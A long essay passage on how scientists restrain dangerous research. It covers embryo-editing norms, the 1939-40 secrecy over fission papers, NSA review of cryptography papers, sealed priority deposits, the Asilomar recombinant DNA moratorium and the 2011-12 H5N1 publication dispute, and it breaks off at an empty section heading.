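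Their criticism may matter less to a company than to a university laboratory. Origin needs investors and patients, and some people are both. NPR interviewed a couple who had invested in the company and donated three embryos because the wife carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer in her family. The request to deny recognition is also hard to apply to Tie, who isn't proposing to break the law. She wants Congress to lift the ban that keeps the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials, and has argued in the journal *Trends in Genetics* that embryo editing is a "moral imperative", according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*.

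Better technology is also weakening the norm, because it rested largely on concerns about safety. In June 2026 researchers at Cambridge and Columbia reported editing single letters of DNA in human embryos with less risk of damaging whole chromosomes, though some edits still missed cells or hit the wrong genes. Amander Clark, a reproductive scientist who took no part in either study, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing "a non-starter" and that the work reopened the possibility. Scientists who disapprove of a practice only because it is unsafe will reasonably object less as it becomes safer, but those who have other reasons to object will need to say so.

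Governments are moving in different directions on heritable genome editing. About 70 countries prohibit it. Japan passed a law in July 2026 that adds criminal penalties, effective July 2027, for implanting edited embryos, according to UA.News' *日本将对生殖系基因组编辑实施惩罚措施*. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), South Africa withdrew its guidance in 2025 after complaints from scientists, ethicists and patient advocates, and a national dialogue in October 2026 opened a wider consultation on its replacement.

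### Restraint that nobody announces

He Jiankui's case became famous because disapproval failed to stop him. When a scientist drops an idea because others would disapprove, nobody hears about it, so evidence that disapproval works has to come from asking scientists what research they avoid.

For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz interviewed 41 researchers from several fields. Many described formal limits such as regulations but felt more constrained by unspoken rules about what they could study or publish. They often learned where a limit lay only after they or a colleague had crossed it. Some avoided animal experiments that might attract activists. Informal pressure clearly changes what scientists do, but it is a poor safeguard when one breach could be a disaster, because researchers often discover the rule only by breaking it.

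For *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009), the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked 10,000 of the association's members in the life sciences specifically about dual-use worries. Fewer than one in five replied. About 15 per cent of the respondents said such worries had led them to change their behaviour, although no rule required it. Some had avoided certain projects or collaborations, and others had limited what they communicated.

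That is encouraging, but people who worry about misuse were probably more likely to answer. If none of the members who ignored the survey had changed anything, the true share would be below 3 per cent. We also can't tell from the answers how dangerous the abandoned work was, or whether people abandoned it out of conscience or fear of colleagues.

More recent interviews suggest why colleagues' disapproval may be weak. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Most were senior, and four-fifths were in the United States. Many had what Nathan and Hyams call an "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding and building things. One AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because he found it "boring and distressing". Interviewees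 tended to treat concern about catastrophic risk as a personal taste that a good scientist didn't need to have.

Those who did care saw themselves as exceptions, and often criticised a neighbouring field rather than their own. A specialist in DNA synthesis was amazed that protein designers had no comparable norms. This is a problem for disapproval as a restraint, because a project's own specialists have the most influence over it, and their critics don't review their papers or hire their students. One microbiologist said he had tried to warn scientists working on horsepox, a relative of smallpox, how controversial their work would be, apparently without effect.

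Nathan and Hyams found most of their interviewees through contacts and recommendations, and don't claim the sample is representative. They also can't tell whether their interviewees really were exceptional. Scientists may care more about these risks than they admit to one another. If so, a few open conversations could make the norm much stronger than it looks now. Some interviewees said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had kept people engaged with the subject. It may do this partly by giving them a second audience whose respect doesn't depend on publishing first.

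### When disapproval backfires

Disapproval can also discourage research that is merely unpopular. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health had come under political attack as a waste of money. The agency defended every grant and withdrew none. Even so, about half of the 82 scientists who answered her survey said they now kept controversial words out of their proposals, and a quarter said they had dropped topics. About a tenth said the attack had strengthened their commitment.

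The pressure in that case came from politicians and campaigners, and scientists may judge one another's work more fairly. But the penalty didn't need to be real to work, and nothing makes it proportionate to the danger. Condemnation also falls on uninvolved researchers. Researchers in China who use CRISPR told Science that the scandal had affected their own work. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, complains that talk of "designer babies" obscures what embryo research could reveal about why so many embryos fail during fertility treatment. A norm against a specific act, such as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, does less of this damage than general suspicion of the field.

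Harsher penalties can also encourage secrecy. If colleagues double the penalty for a breach from 40 to 80, and researchers respond by hiding their work so well that the chance of discovery falls from one in four to one in ten, the expected sanction drops from 10 to 8. Work can also move abroad. He Jiankui discussed setting up a business in "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand, and Charo now fears that patients will travel to unregulated clinics. Punishing people who knew and kept silent would give them a reason to speak up, but also a reason to ask, as Mello did, not to be told. And a researcher who expects every confidant to report him will stop confiding, so nobody will have the chance to talk him out of the work.

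Notoriety can also be a reward. *Time* magazine named He Jiankui one of the hundred most influential people of 2019. After his release in 2022, he gave interviews and was the subject of profiles such as *The Bride of ‘Chinese Frankenstein’* (Berkman 2025). Reports conflict on whether he has a laboratory. WIRED's *BABY MAKER* describes one in south Beijing, while an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, says he admits he has none. The same article says he presents himself as a martyr for the technology. In 2025 he wrote on social media that "Ethics is holding back scientific innovation and progress."

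Attention of this kind would tempt few scientists with a career to protect. It matters more for someone who has already lost his standing, because his colleagues' disapproval can do him little further harm. The remaining limits on He Jiankui are mostly legal. He says the government has confiscated his passport, and he told The Spectator Australia that he won't implant another edited embryo until it is legal and society accepts it.

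## Withholding results while keeping the credit

A scientist who keeps a dangerous result quiet may lose the credit for it, worth 100 in the running example, to a rival who publishes. One remedy is to establish priority by filing the result with someone who records the date and withholds the details until they are safe to publish.

If the paper appears five years later, then at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year its credit is worth 86 today, and a researcher who stays silent loses 14 instead of nearly 100. But if there is only an even chance that it will ever appear, the credit is worth 43 and the loss is 57. A promise of later credit therefore has to be believable. Physicists tried such a scheme for research on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Their first attempt, in 1939, failed, but a second in 1940 succeeded.

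### Szilard's attempt in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, worried about nuclear secrecy before anyone had discovered fission. He saw that if a neutron could make a nucleus release two more, the result might be a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes this as an attempt to control how others used the work. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted to interest the authorities (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the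 versions he then had in mind.

Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought caution meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that fission might make extremely dangerous bombs possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

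The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued for secrecy. Fermi accepted the majority view and asked the journal to hold the papers. When news of the French article arrived, he thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also expected Joliot to agree to secrecy eventually, since the Americans would be able to read his results while he couldn't read theirs.

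On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a fuller plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish priority, and editors would delay printing until they were sure it would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, agreed to take part. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy could work but went along with it.

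Joliot cabled back that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a harmless side effect of fission. Joliot answered that he would publish.

Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics community. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Another reason was that an American news release had wrongly described their March discovery as a confirmation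 of the Washington group's.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the physicists who refused to stop publishing "credit-hungry". That is only partly fair to Joliot, who also had doubts about secrecy that no promise of credit would have removed. A submission date on file with a journal also would not have protected him if another laboratory had ignored the pact and won the publicity and funding.

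Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the group released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain and Germany it led some of them to alert their governments, and it may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

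Most physicists had not thought hard about what their work might lead to. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a weapon seemed so distant to them that they expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did.

### Breit's review committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America mostly continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists who withheld results, because for someone without an established reputation, not publishing was "a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation. The only response came in April 1940, when an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

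Szilard had already begun to do so. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and had asked the editor to hold it until further notice. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, which slows neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after Pegram also asked him to. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, that would also undergo fission.

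On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported the discovery of neptunium, an element that forms when neutrons strike uranium. This was the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. Scientists interested in fission protested, some from as far away as Britain. McMillan and Abelson had failed to see that their work had anything to do with fission, so they were not defying anyone by publishing it. Restraint that depends on each author's judgment can't prevent that kind of mistake.

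Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile proposed a censorship committee that would decide, instead of authors, whether to publish. He made the proposal at a meeting of the National Research Council, in April according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official history of the bomb project, or around the beginning of June according to Weart. The council set up a committee for all fields of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

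An editor who was unsure whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, who circulated it to the subcommittee by mail and told the editor its decision. Harmless papers went to press, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Participation was voluntary, but Smyth congratulated American scientists on their "complete cooperation". Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

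The most important papers to pass through this system announced the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues submitted their first letter in January 1941, and a second followed in March. The *Physical Review* printed both in April 1946. According to a note on Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946), *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, which also gives the date of receipt, the letter was "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war".

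These were among eighteen letters and articles that Tate prepared for release that spring. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that the authors he consulted favoured publication. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that further delay would only hold up research, but he worried about the "spy scare hysteria" of the time. He sent Tate to Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's work on declassification. Tolman replied that an article belonged to its author and that the law did not require an editor to consult anyone, but that a prudent editor would do so.

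Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951, so scientists can evidently delay publication for five years without losing credit. But their case hardly tested whether the recorded date would protect a claim, because no rival had published a competing one in the meantime, and by 1946 the bombing of Nagasaki had made plutonium famous.

### Why American physicists kept quiet in 1940

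Recorded priority can't explain why American physicists kept quiet in 1940, since Weisskopf's cable had offered the French the same thing a year earlier. The war mattered much more. In June 1940 the German army was pursuing the remnants of the French army, and Lawrence thought the United States was already "essentially on a war basis". The war had raised both the expected harm and the weight physicists gave it in the choice inequality with conscience added.

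Competition had also eased. In 1939 a physicist who withheld a discovery could expect the same result to appear in a French journal. By the summer of 1940 the French and British had stopped publishing such work, and the remaining American rivals published through the same few editors. Nearly all important physics papers in the United States passed through Tate's office. Each laboratory therefore had the assurance, which Joliot had lacked, that its rivals would hold back too.

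Breit also had the standing to make the plan credible. He was a new member of the National Academy of Sciences and wrote to editors through one of its committees. Weart thinks the French might have found the earlier plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

Finally, a group now decided whether to publish, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend for overcoming the unilateralist's curse. A physicist who underestimated a paper's danger could no longer publish it alone, as long as the editor noticed that it might be sensitive.

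Even the failure of 1939 may have helped. Wellerstein argues that it got physicists used to thinking about nuclear weapons and led to their first serious system for reviewing publications. But the system never faced years of ordinary competition, because most American physicists soon joined war work and the number of papers reaching the committee fell almost to nothing.

### What the silence achieved

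The strongest claim for the secrecy concerns graphite. German physicists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to be useful. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that if Fermi and Anderson had published their figure, the Germans might have corrected the mistake, and the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

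That is plausible, and his wording is suitably cautious. A published American figure would at least have given the Germans a reason to repeat their measurements. But the choice of moderator was only one obstacle to a German bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, five times the estimate its promoters gave in 1942, and Germany would still have lacked the factories even with a correct figure for carbon. Turner's withheld paper may have mattered as much, because a German reactor would have been far more alarming if its builders had known that it could make material for a bomb. The silence also hurt the Allies. The French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 favoured deuterium, and the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

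Withholding results can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Aidinoff and Kaiser write in *We've Been Here Before* that Flerov's colleague Igor Kurchatov and others pressed Soviet officials harder after noticing the gap in the *Physical Review*.

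The gap in publications was easy to see. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. But the Soviet government had better evidence from its spies. Soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, they reported British and American work on a fission weapon. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit these reports with the Kremlin's new interest in nuclear science. Flerov's letter probably added to a case the spies had already made.

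He could make this inference because many scientists had been publishing on fission before the papers dropped off. If scientists start withholding results while few people are working on a topic, readers are less likely to notice that papers are missing. Breit's committee also let harmless papers through, and more of them would have made the gap less obvious.

The physicists restricted what they published but continued the research. Their restraint was meant to keep a bomb from Hitler, and it protected the American project that built the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, which Seaborg's group had kept out of the journals. Anyone who thinks a German bomb was a serious danger can defend this choice, but it is a poor precedent for restraint meant to keep a technology from everyone.

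The scientists also lost control of the secrecy they had created. Wellerstein describes a gradual change between 1939 and 1943 from self-censorship to journal review, then to secrecy under civilian officials and finally under the army. Most of those involved expected the secrecy to end with the war or soon afterwards. Instead, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced them. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that officials later used the classification system against critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, former Manhattan Project scientists argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could make the same discoveries and secrecy would only slow them slightly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with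 some help from espionage.

### Reviewing cryptography papers before publication

Cryptographers, who design and break codes, agreed to a similar review in peacetime. In the 1970s university researchers developed new methods of encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or would discover weaknesses in its own codes.

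The first confrontations went badly. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that in 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the organisers of an engineering symposium that its cryptography papers might break export law. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, not to disclose an encryption device he had tried to patent, and threatened him with two years in prison if he did. It withdrew the order after protests.

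In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

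By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in this way. It raised concerns about only two, and the parties settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Authors lost little by taking part, because their papers already had a submission date at a journal. But the system was voluntary, so the NSA saw only the papers people chose to send, and the low number of objections doesn't show that few sensitive papers existed.

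Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge useful in real codes, and that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau likewise saw the agreement as the moment when mathematicians lost a freedom that physicists had lost at Los Alamos. The history of fission secrecy gives some support to this fear.

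The voluntary system grew weaker instead of becoming compulsory. It suited a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year in total. The NSA itself worried that as business drew more people into cryptography, a "blockbuster" paper would get past it, because colleagues and journal reviewers could read a manuscript before the agency had finished reviewing it.

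In 1989, Xerox withheld a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, but a reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. By then cryptography had a growing commercial market and many researchers outside the United States, who had no reason to consult the NSA. Cryptographers also lacked the kind of shared enemy that had persuaded researchers to withhold results in 1940, and many thought that publishing strong encryption made the public safer.

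The subject matter also made secrecy harder. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds that governments have much more trouble controlling knowledge than physical assets. Anyone with a computer could apply Merkle's paper, while a leaked paper on plutonium was no use without uranium and a reactor.

### Sealed deposits and timestamps

A scientist can record a discovery without showing it to an editor or an intelligence agency. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes since the eighteenth century. It records the date of each and keeps it closed until the author or a later commission has it opened. In October 1939, six months after turning Szilard down, Joliot, Halban and Kowarski deposited a sealed note on how to produce a nuclear chain reaction. The academy opened it in 1949.

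A cryptographic timestamp does the same job without an academy. The author runs a file through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document. The author publishes the string or has a timestamping service record it. When he releases the file years later, anyone can hash it and check that the strings match. If the claim is short enough to guess, a rival could test guesses against the string, so the author should add random text to the file before hashing it.

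Both methods prove that someone had a document on a certain date, but not that its contents are correct. Someone could also deposit ten conflicting guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. A register that recorded every deposit under its author's name would expose this trick. A referee has to read a result to establish that it is sound, and each additional reader of a dangerous method could leak it. Breit's system was better for checking results, because a few competent physicists read every withheld paper.

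A sealed result also can't influence anyone. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent the academy a sealed manuscript on random processes. He died that June, and the envelope stayed closed until 2000. The manuscript anticipated important parts of a theory that Kiyosi Itô later developed independently, and mathematicians still call that theory Itô calculus. Historians now credit Doeblin, but the manuscript received no citations in the sixty years it was sealed. If credit is measured by citations, a recorded date preserves only the credit that comes after release.

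Publishing a finding without the method, as US advisers recommended in a later dispute over influenza papers, would let researchers keep more of the credit, but it would also show rivals that the experiment works.

Delay is hardest on people at the start of their careers. A professor can wait five years for a paper to appear, but a postdoctoral researcher may need it to get the next job, and a hiring committee can't judge the work from a string of characters. Anderson could hold back his thesis without harming his prospects because the war effort needed physicists, and the people in charge of the secret work knew what he had done. A young biologist in peacetime would have no such employer. Extra pay, as Szilard suggested, would help with living expenses but not with getting a job. A funder could instead appoint a few cleared reviewers to certify, without giving details, that a candidate had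 completed important work, and offer a fellowship to cover the delay.

The more reliably researchers can get credit for results they withhold, the more reason they have to start hazardous research. Suppose a researcher knows that a hazardous experiment has an even chance of success, and that a successful result will be too dangerous to publish for five years. Without recorded priority, he expects no credit for it and chooses a safe project worth 40 to him. With a reliable record, success is worth 86 to him today, so the experiment is worth 43 and he chooses it instead. A funder could avoid this by reserving delayed credit for researchers who came upon an unexpected danger, or whose plans had passed a safety review before they began.

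## Voluntary moratoria: recombinant DNA and influenza research

In a voluntary moratorium, researchers agree to stop doing certain experiments, usually for a limited time, whereas the physicists who kept their fission papers out of the journals went on experimenting. The two best-known cases come from biology. In 1974 molecular biologists put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, and their moratorium led to safety rules that most of the field accepted. In 2012 influenza researchers stopped trying to make H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, spread more easily between mammals. That moratorium settled very little, and the US government has since paused, reviewed and finally banned funding for such research.

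### The parts of a moratorium

A moratorium starts when people whom other researchers will follow call for one. Their warning about the danger is more believable if they would have to stop their own work. But researchers in that position usually want to resume as soon as they can, and they may have a lot of influence over when that happens.

A call for a moratorium has to specify which experiments it covers. If it covers too much, researchers who see no danger in their own work will ignore it. If it is vague, nobody can tell whether a colleague has broken the moratorium.

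No inspector checks that laboratories comply, but researchers who publish during the moratorium expose their own violation. This is a fairly good check on anyone in a hurry for credit, but it doesn't catch a laboratory that quietly keeps working and publishes a few months after the moratorium ends, ahead of everyone who complied.

A moratorium can end on a fixed date, after an event such as a conference, or when someone has met a condition such as writing new rules. How much a laboratory loses by joining depends heavily on when it expects the moratorium to end. In the running example, a laboratory loses 10 by giving up the hazardous project permanently. If every laboratory instead stops for seven months and then resumes with the same chance of being first, the project's value falls by less than 1, from 50 to about 49, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Laboratories therefore lose little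 by joining a short moratorium, but they are still tempted to break it, because one that secretly carried on would be almost certain to win.

When the work resumes, the danger will be the same as before unless something replaces the moratorium, such as safety rules, a review committee or a funder's conditions.

### Berg's experiment and the 1974 letter

Paul Berg's decision to stop an experiment was the first step towards the recombinant DNA moratorium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a tumour virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium in 1972. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous. Berg decided not to continue after talking it over with colleagues and friends. His decision became well known, and Maxine Singer later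 praised it.

His restraint affected only one laboratory, and the technique soon became much easier. At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described methods that would let scientists combine DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited by what they could now study, but some were alarmed. The attendees voted to ask the president of the US National Academy of Sciences for a group to examine the risks, and Singer and her co-chair, Dieter Söll, made the request in a public letter. The academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

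In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published their own letter, asking scientists around the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They urged only caution with a third kind, which used DNA from animals. The moratorium was to last until an international meeting had considered the risks.

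The letter was persuasive partly because of who had signed it. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, wrote that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". It included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together and so had the most to gain from using it. Their willingness to give up their lead made it harder to dismiss the danger as imaginary.

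Grace reports that everyone adhered to the moratorium, although some scientists disagreed with it. Although a secret breach is possible, her account is credible because the field was small, the methods were new enough for specialists to know who was using them, the moratorium was short, and researchers expected to be allowed to resume.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, it drew over a hundred scientists, lawyers and journalists, and about 15 per cent of those attending were journalists. Berg organised it with Singer, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin. They scheduled talks on the new science as well as the risks, partly because they thought the scientists would get bored discussing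 only the risks.

Nobody had a record of accidents with recombinant organisms to go by. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural selection would put the new organisms at a disadvantage outside the laboratory, so they posed no risk to the public. Others worked through scenarios, such as altered gut bacteria spreading around the world. Assessing these arguments required knowledge of virology, bacteriology and the spread of infectious disease, and Grace thinks the participants probably lacked some of it. Many participants called the dangers speculative.

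The organisers matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary careful practice to specially built laboratories. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. The participants also agreed to postpone some experiments, including work with known carcinogens and toxin genes. This let most researchers return to work with precautions, and argue about which ones an experiment needed rather than whether to do it at all.

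The conference approved the organisers' document by a large majority. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, voted against it, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Watson and Cohen had both signed the 1974 letter, so they had supported the pause but objected to the rules that replaced it.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. A laboratory that broke the rules now risked its funding as well as its colleagues' disapproval. Researchers without NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to Grace.

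The guidelines faced a harder test than the moratorium had. In 1977 *Science* reported that San Francisco researchers racing a Harvard team to clone the rat insulin gene had used a DNA carrier before the NIH certified it. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The breach seems to have endangered nobody, but it suggests that perfect compliance during the seven-month moratorium is weak evidence of how scientists would behave over several years of competition.

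The NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. Scientists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than people had thought in 1975. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing its guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) covers natural microbes that cause disease in humans as well as genetically altered ones. The 1976 guidelines had covered altered DNA because that was the subject of the moratorium, although a natural pathogen can be much more dangerous than most altered organisms. The draft would also reduce paperwork for low-risk work. If an institution receives any NIH money, the draft applies to all its work, including privately funded projects. Institutions would have to give a written assurance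 of compliance that the NIH approves every four years, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026). The agency was still considering the draft in late November.

### Who set the agenda at Asilomar

Asilomar has become the standard example of scientists regulating themselves, though critics think people draw the wrong lesson from it. AI researchers met there in 2017 to agree on principles for their own field, and in 2025 biologists used the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference to warn against mirror life.

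Krimsky argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that Asilomar's organisers had reduced a wide range of worries to a technical question about laboratory accidents. They excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), added that scientists had defined the problem as one that only they could solve. She argued that when Congress later threatened to legislate, they united around the view that the danger was small, although the evidence did not yet justify it. Benjamin Hurlbut, who blamed scientific leaders for the unclear limits on embryo editing, objects that the way people remember Asilomar has taught scientists that they should decide which dangers deserve attention, while the public and the law react afterwards.

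There is good evidence that self-interest played a part. One participant called the agreed guidelines "probably the fastest route towards the science we know", according to Harvard International Review, and many feared heavy legislation if the meeting failed. Grace also lists the risks of legislation and legal liability among the factors that influenced events. But safety rules adopted to avoid legislation can still be good, and fear of legislation may even have made these rules stricter, since weak ones would have been less likely to satisfy Congress.

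Berg defended the narrow agenda in *Nature* in 2008. He wrote that the organisers had deliberately left out the ethical questions, partly because safety already filled the programme and partly because applications such as altering human genes were still remote. He also thought the presence of so many journalists had helped win the public's trust. His reasons for the agenda are fair grounds for concentrating on accidents at a four-day meeting, but they don't explain why almost everyone who decided how much risk was acceptable belonged to the field that wanted to take that risk.

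The Asilomar participants had less excuse for treating military use as a remote concern. The Soviet Union had just set up Biopreparat, whose biological weapons scientists later used genetic engineering. The conference could hardly have stopped them, but discussing weapons might have made the participants less confident that safer laboratories would solve the problem.

Outsiders had a say in a dispute over research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that needed high containment. Some of its biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the issue. The city council called a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended it, and appointed a panel of residents from outside the field, including Krimsky.

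Early in 1977 the panel recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards. The council then made these rules local law and also applied them to research without federal funding. Both sides can cite the result as support. The residents mostly accepted the scientists' rules, which suggests that the rules were not merely self-serving. But the residents also understood the subject within a few months, imposed no lasting ban, and closed a gap the NIH had left, so the fear that lay people would panic was a poor reason to exclude them.

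### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 two laboratories submitted papers showing that an altered H5N1 virus could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one study and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. H5N1 rarely passes from birds to people and even more rarely between people. The World Health Organization (WHO) put its death rate at 60 per cent among known human cases, though Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths* that this figure leaves out people who caught the virus and never saw a doctor. Critics feared that a virus with even a fraction of that death rate could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic, or that somebody would misuse the published method.

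The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to assess the papers. In December 2011 all 23 voting members recommended that the journals leave out key parts and give them only to researchers who needed to know. The journals and the scientists agreed, although no law required them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists.

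Nobody produced a workable plan. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the WHO in Geneva and called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, saying that the work was less dangerous than it had first appeared. But Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was also no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency would take on the job. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

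Gregory Breit's committee could restrict fission papers in this way in 1940 because nearly all the physicists who needed them worked in one country and many knew one another. Influenza researchers worked around the world, and public-health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a strong claim to see the results. The board was also considering finished papers that several people had already read, so it was late to devise a way to keep them secret.

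### The pause of 2012 and 2013

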